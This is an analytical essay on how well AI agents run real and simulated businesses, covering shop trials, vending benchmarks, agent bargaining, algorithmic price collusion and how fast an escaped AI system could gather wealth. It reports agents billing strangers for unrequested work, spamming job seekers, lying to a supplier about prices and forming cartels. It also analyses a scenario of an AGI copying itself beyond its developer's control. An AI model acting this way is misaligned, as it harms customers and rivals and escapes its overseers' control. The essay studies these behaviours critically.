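On the same assumptions, the shop would need sales of about $1,100 a day to break even, roughly eight times its actual sales. Luna estimated about $500 a day, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. At a 50 percent margin, that would cover only the rent. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that in April Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

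Rent alone was nearly twice the shop's sales, so even a good human manager would have lost money without attracting far more customers. Luna did not choose the rent, but it selected the stock and set the prices. It asked $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

If a human manager in San Francisco costs $7,000 a month, Luna's computing bill of $4,000 is about 57 percent of that, far above the 3 percent of human cost that Redwood Research estimates for tasks that models can do. One likely reason is that Luna runs around the clock, so it uses computing even when nobody is buying anything.

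Luna was also a forgetful and very lenient manager. It failed to schedule any staff for opening day. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later wrote an attendance policy and forgot about it. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts before Luna did anything. Even then, Andon Labs had to prompt it to look for its own policy and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision.

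Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," one employee told the New York Times. Another described Luna to Pirate Wires (2026) as "a damn near non-entity" and was more worried about its failure to make money than about the dismissal.

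Luna remained lenient after the change to a stronger model. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee warned of a half-hour delay but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded the incident as "no issue".

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Its starting budget was a little over $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona read the lease, listed urgent tasks such as registering the food business, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. The baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona manages them over Slack.

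The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, or nearly $300 a day. That is more than twice Andon Market's daily sales, probably because people buy coffee far more often than candles. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimates that 50 to 80 customers came each day, so the average customer spent roughly $4 to $6.

Mona also made two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers so he could give away coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the $4,000 includes both payments, they account for nearly a third of it. Few ordinary cafés could sell the name of a pastry, so some of Mona's income may have come from the café's fame.

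By early May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the money was left, according to UNB. PYMNTS reported that business had "boomed", while Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) said the café was struggling to make a profit. The sales and balance don't show which is right, because they cover less than a month and most of the spending was on setting up. Mona's first tasks included a $13,000 deposit, which a business normally gets back. Judging daily trading would also require the café's running costs.

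Mona's purchases are clearer evidence of a problem. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf for customers to see. When The Tico Times (2026) visited, the shelf also held nine litres of coconut milk and 6,000 napkins.

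### Agents told to make money online

Bottleneck Labs, which tests AI agents, has run two trials of AI-run online businesses, and neither produced any revenue from customers. Online businesses should suit an AI better than shops do, because they need no premises or on-site staff.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a test in which GPT 5.6 Sol had 24 hours to expand GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. The model received $350, full control of a computer, an email account and unlimited computing power. It found several ways to improve the app but decided its time was better spent on growth. It then failed to post on Reddit or the product-listing site Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple and Meta, so it could not reach customers.

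As the deadline approached, it paid $99.50 for a campaign that gave 50 testers an incentive to buy the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, although the model's balance fell by only $99.50. Computing costs may explain the difference. Some of the obstacles came from the test itself, because its system for issuing payment cards was broken. The model also failed to detect that its browser had used up the computer's memory, and the resulting crash stopped work for three hours.

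Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the larger trial. Seven leading models each received a computer, $300 in a bank account and an instruction to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, the agents had sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became a user. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check public software projects for faults. When email services blocked its messages, it began sending invoices instead, because the payment company Stripe would deliver them. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not requested. Grok 4.5, from xAI, collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and repeatedly offered to rewrite their résumés, until one complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. Most of the other agents spent much of the trial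 in sleep mode, one for more than 40 hours straight.

The seven agents spent about $360 of their capital and $2,800 on computing, or about $450 each. At that cost, an owner of many such agents would profit if one attempt in ten produced a business worth more than $4,500. Seven attempts are too few to rule out a one-in-ten success rate, which would produce seven straight failures almost half the time. But many owners could run such agents, and strangers are less likely to read each new offer as they receive more of them.

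A longer contest started similarly. According to *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results*, seven programming agents with $100 each had built seven working products within two weeks but had no customers. Blocked accounts cannot fully explain the lack of customers, because a person handled distribution for the agents, but two weeks is a short time to find a first customer.

### Claims of zero-employee companies that make money

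Some operators say their AI-run companies are already successful. Well-known examples include Felix Craft, an agent that the writer Nat Eliason set up to build a business, and Polsia, a platform that charges people a subscription to have AI run companies for them. Revenue from such ventures, even when real, can be poor evidence that an AI can run a business alone.

It matters who chose the product and who brought the audience. Suppose an agent sells a $30 guide to a writer's 100,000 followers, and one in 100 buys it, for $30,000 in sales. If the agent had only 11 visitors, as the agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial did, the same buying rate would bring in about $3. Most of the value in this example comes from the writer's followers, a complementary asset that the model did not create. A fair test would compare the agent's sales with what the writer could have earned by selling the same guide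 without it.

An AI-run business may also be selling the idea of AI-run business. Felix Craft's first product was a guide to using AI agents. Demand for such a guide comes from people who hope to copy the success, and that demand would not help an agent that sold insurance or shoes.

A platform can also make money while the companies on it do not. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $50 a month and their companies earn an average of $10 a month. The platform takes in $50,000 a month, and its customers together lose $40,000 a month. Judging the companies would require the earnings of all of them, including those their owners abandoned, not just the platform's revenue or the earnings of its most successful company.

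Finally, computing costs can turn a profit into a loss. An agent that sells $3,000 of goods a month at a 50 percent margin would earn $1,500 before computing costs, but would lose $2,500 after paying a computing bill as large as Luna's. A fixed-price subscription or free credits from a model developer can hide this cost for a while.

In September 2026 Andon Labs also opened a platform for AI-run businesses, Pion, on which a person sets the strategy and a coordinating agent passes tasks to other models. The businesses on it were still losing money, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

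### Help, publicity and missing comparisons

The trials are few and short, and they tested very different businesses.

| Trial | Model | Starting money | Period covered | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not stated | about a month | not stated | a loss |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | not stated | several months | $2,649 partway through one quarter | few loss-making weeks |
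| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Fable 5 | $100,000 | 4 to 5 months | about $20,000 | a loss of about $40,000 or $62,000 |
| Stockholm café | Gemini | over $21,000 | under a month | over $5,700 | under $5,000 left |
| Bottleneck Labs, one model | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | none | a loss of $447 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | seven leading models | $2,100 | 72 hours | none | a loss of nearly $3,200 |

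None of these tests included a matched business run by people, so the losses do not show that the AI did worse than a person would have. Plenty of new gift shops lose money in their first five months, and most people with $300 and three days would also fail to start a profitable company. A better test would be to open several similar shops with equal budgets, some run by AI, some by people, and some by people with AI. The last group matters most because an AI-only firm would have to compete with firms that use both.

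Publicity also makes the results hard to interpret. The café attracts curious visitors, and Andon Market has advertised on its website that it appeared on the front page of the New York Times. An ordinary AI-run shop would not get this free advertising, so its sales would probably be lower. However, fame also attracts people who want to make the AI fail, such as reporters carrying forged board documents, a problem few shopkeepers face.

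The amount of human help varied too. Andon Labs reminded Luna of its own rules, and Anthropic's employees warned Claudius before it broke the law. Without this help, the losses might have been larger. But Bottleneck Labs gave its agents very little help and some faulty equipment, so a more careful owner might have got better results from the same models.

The operators also have an interest in the outcome. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for Andon Labs, and Anthropic sells the model that ran its own shop. A funny failure can get as much press coverage as a success, so these interests do not all favour good results, but they make the public more likely to hear about the eggs and the blue blazer than about an ordinary week of sales. Andon Labs now wants people to use its platform,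 so its admission that its businesses lose money is more credible than a claim of profit would be.

### Which failures would a better model fix?

Some of these failures look like limits of the models, and newer models should overcome them. Others depend on customers, websites and competitors.

| Failure | Example | Would a better model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Luna lost track of its attendance policy | Probably, with better memory tools |
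| Poor stock control | Mona bought eggs for a café with no stove | Probably |
| Giving in to customers | Claudius gave away discounts and goods | Probably, though tricks will improve too |
| Leniency with staff | Luna excused a shop that opened 91 minutes late | Only if its training or instructions change |
| Spam and false invoices | Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,350 | Only if its training or instructions change |
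| Lack of trust | Email services blocked the agents' messages | Partly, since trust also needs a record |
| No customers | Seven agents attracted 11 visitors | Uncertain |
| An ordinary product | Andon Market sold candles and books | Only if it found something better to sell |

Memory and stock control are the most promising cases. Project Vend reduced its losses largely by showing Claudius what each item had cost and making it check before it quoted a price. Ordinary software can do much of this even if the model doesn't improve. A café's ordering system could refuse any ingredient that isn't on the menu, which would have stopped most of Mona's strange purchases.

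Better instructions can also make a model harder to talk into a bad deal. Anthropic says such instructions helped with Claudius's tendency to give unwise discounts, but its employees moved on to other tricks. A shop open to the public has to resist every customer. If each of 1,000 customers tries a trick that works once in 200 attempts, the shop loses about five items. It can survive losing cans of drink, but perhaps not gold bars, which Anthropic's employees tried to buy below market value.

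A more intelligent model could be just as lenient, because leniency may come from how developers train the model. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training to be helpful, which made it act more like a friend than a shopkeeper. Developers could train a harder negotiator, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. But the Bottleneck Labs trial shows how an agent told to make money can harm other people without earning anything. Its owner would have to deal with the complaints and perhaps lawsuits.

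A lack of customers is harder to attribute to the models' limitations. The agents in the start-up race could all build a product, and so can many people now that programming is cheap. The surge in new iPhone apps has shown that more products do not bring more customer attention. A stronger model might find a need others had missed, write better advertisements or do work so good that customers recommend it. But it could not increase the hours people spend looking at advertisements, and competitors could use similar models to compete for those hours.

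Trust also takes time to build. Website operators cannot easily tell a useful agent from a spammer, so they block both, and they have more reason to be careful with a cleverer agent. A human owner can remove some of these barriers by opening the accounts and vouching for the business. The business still needs months of satisfied customers, and neither Bottleneck Labs trial lasted more than three days.

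Even a model that made none of Luna's mistakes might not make Andon Market rich. Other gift shops could rent the same model, so the savings would probably go to customers through lower prices or to landlords through higher rents. Competitors could also copy almost everything about Andon Market, since Luna had stocked it largely with goods that anyone can order from Amazon.

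## What a stronger model earns against weaker ones

A business with a stronger model than its competitors might earn more until they upgrade too. How long the advantage lasts depends on where the extra money comes from.

Suppose a better model earns a shop an extra $5,000 a year, with $3,000 coming from negotiating lower prices with suppliers and $2,000 from throwing away less stock. If the suppliers get equally good negotiators, the $3,000 disappears, even if rival shops still use a weaker model. The $2,000 lasts until rivals also cut their waste, and competition then passes the saving on to customers. The shop loses its extra profit in both cases, but cutting waste produces an overall gain, while harder bargaining mostly moves money from one party to another.

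### One vending machine for a simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to overcharge, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

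At first, models struggled mainly to work steadily. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model tested on the original version had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the model forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. The best models now work steadily all year and also buy at lower prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances.

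| Model | Balance after a year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |

The balances leave out computing costs, which were $810 a run for Astra and $104 for Sol. Subtracting them cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, a difference well within the margin of error for a handful of runs.

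According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Astra's balance is a quarter of that, so a better model could still earn much more, at least in the simulation. The simulated vending machine also has customers from the first day, while most of the AI-run online businesses in the previous section never found any. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AIs compete by running real businesses, the sites on display have lost between $18 and $503.

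The simulation gives a rough estimate of what a lead over competitors is worth. Andon Labs calculates that the best score has risen by about $822 a month and that the best Chinese models trail the best Western ones by about 111 days. A model with a 111-day lead would earn about $3,000 more per machine per year than its rivals. But if they catch up after 111 days, it would earn only about $900 of that.

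A model can lead in general ability and still be mediocre at running a shop. Claude Fable 5.2, run at its most expensive setting, topped Artificial Analysis's general index in November 2026, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. But it came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and recalled the paper describing it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and negotiated weakly. Because it recognised the test, its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

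Some of the other models' profit came from deceiving suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price, which saved Opus 26 percent. A more careful supplier would have asked for an invoice. Profit from this kind of deception would therefore probably shrink once suppliers used better models, but a model could still profit by finding cheaper suppliers.

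### Three machines side by side

In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored only on its own balance. Andon Labs ran four of these games among its three newest entrants in September 2026.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
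| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

Sol, which did best alone, also did best against competitors, winning three of the four Arena games. It finished with 46 percent more than the average of the other two models when alone, but only 31 percent more in the Arena. Four games are too few to measure this precisely, and the Arena may have a different number of customers per machine.

All three models still made good money, but nobody could open a fourth machine beside theirs. The games show how three sellers divide a market, but not how much profit would be left if anyone could enter it.

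An earlier set of games shows how a model can profit directly from weaker competitors. Futurism reports that Claude steered rivals toward expensive suppliers and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to those that urgently needed stock. A rival that could find its own suppliers would have had no reason to pay that markup.

### Claude agents bargaining for employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is better evidence on bargaining, because the people and the goods were real. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend in a marketplace on Slack. The agents wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

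Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one run counted, an all-Opus one, and the employees did not know which until the end. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

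In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus also got better prices. Across all four runs, it sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences are large. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

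The two estimates also suggest what happens when everyone upgrades. If they simply add up, as Anthropic's statistical model assumes, prices change as follows.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price compared with Haiku on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

When both sides use Opus, the price returns almost to its original level, because the stronger model's price advantage came from facing a weaker one.

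Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. The $5.55 gap exaggerates Opus's advantage because the two averages cover different items. For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

The deal totals show little sign that better agents created value by finding trades that weaker ones miss. The four runs produced 782 deals, or about 196 each, while the all-Opus run that counted produced 186. Opus users' extra deals in the mixed runs may therefore have come largely at the expense of Haiku users.

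A developer could profit from such an upgrade even if its customers as a group did not. The average employee took part in 5.4 deals in the run that counted. With a price advantage of about $2.57 a deal, switching from Haiku to Opus would be worth roughly $14 to one person, whichever model the others used. If the developer charged $10 for the switch, every employee would have a reason to pay. If all 69 paid, their price advantages would cancel out, and the developer would collect $690.

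However, people would have to know they needed the upgrade. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that chance could easily produce. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A customer who can't see the loss may keep using the cheaper model, and the other side can keep profiting from that loss.

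Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Agents told to bargain aggressively did not sell significantly more items, and they did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic says its results on model strength resemble those of a 2025 study of model size and negotiation by Shenzhe Zhu, Jiao Sun and colleagues. But it notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in the same year that people's instructions to their agents do affect the results.

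### How buyers choose between AI sellers

A better product earns more only if buyers notice it is better. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped for 100 simulated customers among 300 simulated businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast response gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. A seller in such a market would gain more by spending money on speed than on its product, until buyers got agents that compared offers properly.

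Buyers who learn from experience can instead reward a small difference in quality heavily. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users choosing among competing models for answers to factual questions. Users became more likely to return to a model after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one.

Qwen3 was the most accurate model, with a score of 60 compared with 43 for the runner-up, Kimi K2.5. When both were available from the start, Qwen3 eventually received 58 percent of the questions and Kimi 16 percent, so a model about 1.4 times as accurate got almost four times as many questions. When Qwen3 entered halfway through, it still took first place, but with only 36 percent, so being available from the start was a large advantage. The simulation kept each model's accuracy fixed and had no prices, so it doesn't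 show how much of this lead Qwen3 would keep if its competitors improved, or how much profit the lead would bring.

### When AI sellers keep prices high

The two sellers in the translation example would both earn more if they kept the price up instead of undercutting each other. If they agree to do so, they form a cartel, which is generally illegal. If each keeps its price up only because it expects the other to match any cut, economists call it tacit coordination, which is much harder to prosecute.

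Models in the Arena have tried to form cartels without being told to. In six games in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, according to a 2026 news item from Inc. Russia. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched that price. Sol then complained to the simulated management that Opus had broken the agreement.

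Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day. At $2.15, each sells 30 and makes $19.50. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, about $38 more that day. After the others match its price, Sol makes $19.20 a day, 30 cents less than before, so it would take about four months to lose that gain. If the others had responded by selling at $1.50, Sol would have lost its entire $19.50 daily profit and been worse off after two days.

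High prices are therefore easiest to maintain when rivals respond quickly and harshly. If undercutting wins the whole market until rivals respond, and nobody makes any profit afterwards, then cooperation pays as long as

time rivals take to respond < time the market is expected to last ÷ number of sellers

In a market expected to last 120 days, two sellers can keep prices high if each would respond to a price cut within 60 days. With 20 sellers, the limit is six days. Human managers might take longer than that to notice a cut, but software can check every competitor's price each minute. AI could therefore keep prices high in markets with too many sellers for human managers to do so.

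The rule depends on sellers seeing one another's prices. If agents negotiate each sale in private, as they could in many business markets, a seller can undercut without its rivals noticing. Large differences in cost or quality also make coordination harder, because the stronger seller has more to gain from a price war.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether language models would coordinate without communicating. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each could see past prices and its own results, and their instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning cooperation. The economists ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, though lower when the instructions reminded the models that undercutting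 would increase sales. The models' written plans suggest that they kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

GPT-4 is a very old model, and newer ones differ a great deal. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs found that its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time. If many firms rent the same model, whether they compete could depend on how one developer trained it. Even a hundred firms might not compete if they all ran copies of a model that avoided undercutting. Any change the developer made to the model would also affect all of them at once.

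The evidence that cartels are profitable is weak. Opus 5 earned its balance of $11,182 in the solo test, although Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as a result of the July games. In those games, Opus broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. The models also knew they were in a simulation, where breaking the law had no consequences.

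The GPT-4 experiment had only two sellers and the Arena only three, and no newcomers could join either. With free entry, high prices attract more sellers. In the translation example, a price of just under $30 leaves a margin of about $20 per job, or $20 million a month on a million jobs. If each seller has fixed costs of $1 million a month, new firms have a reason to enter until there are 20 sellers, each with 50,000 jobs and just enough income to cover its costs. Customers still pay almost $30, but none of the sellers earns a rent.

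A newcomer might also win customers by charging less instead of cooperating, which would bring the price down for everyone. Sellers could keep their high profits only if something else kept newcomers out, such as a licensing requirement or a shortage of computing power.

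## How fast a single AI system could accumulate wealth

An AI system that keeps its own earnings can buy more computing with them, use the computing to do more paid work, and reinvest the income again. If it starts with W dollars, and each dollar it spends on computing brings in R dollars by the end of the month, then

wealth after n months = W × Rⁿ

The table shows how long the system would take to turn $1 million into $1 billion.

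| Income per dollar of computing each month | Time needed |
|---|---|
| $1.01 | 58 years |
| $1.05 | 142 months, or almost 12 years |
| $1.10 | 6 years |
| $1.25 | 31 months |
| $1.50 | 17 months |
| $2.00 | 10 months |

A return of 5 percent a month is excellent, about 80 percent a year, but a system earning it would still need more than a decade to grow its money a thousandfold. To grow rich quickly, it would have to earn closer to 50 percent a month and keep doing so while its business grew that much.

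### What a dollar of computing earns

The return has to cover more than the cost of running the model. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study AI systems that could pay for their own operation, and they give this condition for breaking even:

expected revenue ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Leaving out one cost can make a loss look like a profit. A system that takes in $1.05 for each dollar it spends on successful jobs loses money if it also spends 6 cents on failed ones.

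Qu and colleagues find little evidence that any AI system can break even for long. They mention a claim on LinkedIn that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose developer says it costs about $1 an hour to run. At that price, the blogging agent would have spent $168 and taken in $1.19 for each dollar spent. If it could keep reinvesting its revenue at the same return, it would multiply its money by 1,000 in about 40 weeks. But 1,000 such agents would publish two million posts a week and would be unlikely to attract 1,000 times as many readers.

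Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site, describes free software called Automaton that lets anyone run an AI agent with its own digital wallet. The agent spends less when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Automaton makes it easy to start a self-funding agent, but the agent still has to find customers.

Most of the AI-run businesses described earlier earned less than they spent on computing. By the rough budget for Andon Market, Luna earned about 50 cents per dollar of computing, after paying for inventory but before rent and wages. A near-term AGI should do much better, but it would then face other limits.

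### Why a high return would fall

A small price cut by a competitor can remove a 5 percent margin. If another firm rents the same model and charges 4 percent less, a system that earned $1.05 for each dollar it spent has to match the price and then earns less than $1.01. At that rate, it needs 72 years to reach $1 billion. If the rival charges 5 percent less, the system loses money on every job.

A larger margin attracts more rivals. Suppose the system at first earns $1.50 for each dollar it spends, but the 50-cent margin halves every four months, which is about how long open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones in early 2026. Its initial $1 million would then never grow beyond about $16 million, even if it kept reinvesting.

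Even without rivals, the system would run out of customers. At a steady $1.50, it would have to sell about $1 billion of work in the 17th month, more than a sixth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and about twice that average six months later. After another 11 months, its sales would reach almost $12 trillion a year, more than the $10 trillion that people might earn worldwide from computer-based work. Well before then, it would have to cut its prices or take lower-paying jobs.

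Computing would also become harder to buy. In the 17th month, the system would spend about $660 million on it. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, that pays for about 450,000 chips running day and night. Anthropic books its capacity long in advance, so a newcomer that needed this much at short notice would probably pay more. If the price of computing rose by 20 percent, the return would fall from $1.50 to $1.25, and the first billion would take 31 months instead of 17, while a 50 percent rise would end the growth.

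Late payment also slows growth. The table assumes the system gets its money back every month. If each job takes a month and the customer pays two months later, the same 17 rounds of reinvestment take more than four years.

Returns could instead rise with wealth if the system used its profits to improve itself, as in scenarios where one AI gains a decisive economic advantage. But a system with a few million dollars can't pay for a training run that costs billions, so it would need an asset more valuable than its cash to grow quickly from the start.

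### Alpha, Alice and the hedge fund

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (2021), Mark Xu argues that an escaped AGI would already own a valuable asset, namely itself. Xu based the piece on interviews with Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk.

The essay begins with a simple story about how AI could wipe out humanity. A company called Alpha spends $1 trillion developing an AGI called Alice. Alice puts a copy of itself on the internet, outside Alpha's control. Alpha has to pay an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making its own copies of Alice behave as it wants. The escaped copy doesn't pay this tax, so it outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world.

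Xu and Shulman doubt this story because Alpha would start with 100 to a million times Alice's resources. Alice could therefore gain much of the world's wealth only if the alignment tax slowed Alpha down enormously.

The essay compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, or 0.01 percent of the fund's money. In the essay's example, catching up takes 13 years even if the employee doubles the yearly growth rate by behaving unethically. But much of the fund's value lies in its secret trading strategies, which the employee knows and could sell to other funds. So the employee may have left with closer to 10 percent of the fund's value than 0.01 percent.

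Alice's equivalent of the trading strategies is its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model can do. Alpha also has hardware and customers, but its future income depends heavily on the weights. The essay estimates what they would be worth to Beta, a competitor that has no comparable model, on three assumptions:

- Being the only seller of Alice's work is worth one to three times what Alice cost to train, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion.
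- A second seller cuts the total profit in half.
- Beta wins 10 to 50 percent of the market.

Beta might do badly if customers stay with Alpha, distrust a runaway AGI, or fear lawsuits over stolen technology. It might do well if it operates in a country where Alpha can't sell, or already owns robots or chip factories.

Xu and Shulman then argue that the whole market would be enormous. If investors see AGI coming, they will bid up the price of chips and researchers until training a model returns perhaps three times its cost, but not 30 times. Here they draw on Christiano's argument that someone would already have paid for a weaker system six months earlier. Investment in AGI would then take up a moderate share of the world's wealth, and Alice's weights would be worth a similar amount.

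That last step leaves out competing developers. If investors put so much money into AGI, they would probably fund several developers, and a company that already has a model as good as Alice would have little reason to buy Alice.

### Checking the essay's numbers

The essay's 13 years is correct only on an unusual reading of "2x higher yearly growth rate". The time a smaller fortune needs to catch up with a larger one is

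years = ln(size of the gap) ÷ ln(smaller fortune's yearly growth factor ÷ larger fortune's yearly growth factor)

Closing a 10,000-fold gap in 13 years requires the employee's wealth to double relative to the fund's every year. If the fund grows by 5 percent a year, the employee's wealth has to grow by 110 percent. Most people would take a growth rate twice as high to mean 10 percent instead of 5 percent, which would not come close to closing the gap in that time.

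| The larger fortune is bigger by a factor of | Relative wealth doubles every year | 10 percent growth against 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 years | 99 years |
| 10,000 | 13 years | 198 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 years | 297 years |

A commenter called Hoagy noticed the problem and calculated that closing the 10,000-fold gap would take 189 years. That figure is slightly too low because the employee gains only about 4.8 percent on the fund each year (1.10 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.048), not 5 percent. The correction supports Xu and Shulman, who use the employee to show how slow it would be to catch up with money alone.

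Hoagy also points out that investment companies can grow much faster by attracting other people's money, as BlackRock did. An AI system with a good trading record might do the same, but its clients would have to trust their savings to a system they could not sue. The system also would not own the money it managed. A 1 percent fee on $100 billion would bring in $1 billion a year.

The estimate for the weights contains a mistake as well. The essay's three assumptions amount to

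value to Beta = value of a monopoly × share of profit that survives competition × Beta's share of the market

At the low end, this gives $1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1, or $50 billion, which matches the essay. At the high end, it gives $3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5, or $750 billion. The essay's figure is $1.5 trillion because it leaves out the halving of profits. The corrected range is still 500 to 7,500 times the employee's $100 million, so the mistake doesn't undermine the argument.

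The assumption that profits would halve is a bigger problem. Ben Pace objected that a price war between two sellers could cut profits by much more than half, as in the translation example. Xu replied that he was unsure, and that he had briefly looked for data on what happens when a monopoly gains a competitor but found none. If only 5 percent of the profit survived, the weights would be worth between $5 billion and $75 billion to Beta. Halving would be more realistic if both companies were short of computing power.

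Alice would also receive less than the weights were worth to Beta. Weights are easy to copy, so Beta would worry that Alice might sell them to another company too, and Alice could not make a legally binding promise not to. Beta could also take the weights and refuse to pay, because Alice could not sue.

### Copied weights when leads are short

A monopoly is worth $1 trillion only if it lasts long enough to earn that much. Spread evenly over five years, $1 trillion is about $17 billion a month. If an open-weight model matches Alice after four months, Beta's extra profit ends then, and the weights are worth only a fifteenth of the corrected estimate.

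| When Beta gets the weights | Months until anyone can download an equal model | Value to Beta |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, with a five-year lead | 60 | $50 billion to $750 billion |
| At launch, with a four-month lead | 4 | $3 billion to $50 billion |
| Three months after launch, with a four-month lead | 1 | $0.8 billion to $12.5 billion |

Beta would also lose part of this time installing the model and finding customers. With only a month left, it might prefer to wait for the free model, which would not expose it to a lawsuit.

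However, Alpha would spend $1 trillion on weights only if it expected a lead longer than four months or had misjudged its competitors. A short lead therefore makes it less likely that an escaped AGI would be as valuable as Alice.

Alice could instead keep its weights secret and sell its own work, much as the employee could start a new hedge fund. It would then have to compete with all the copies Alpha was renting out, and would again be reinvesting whatever margin was left.

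### Is wealth the right measure?

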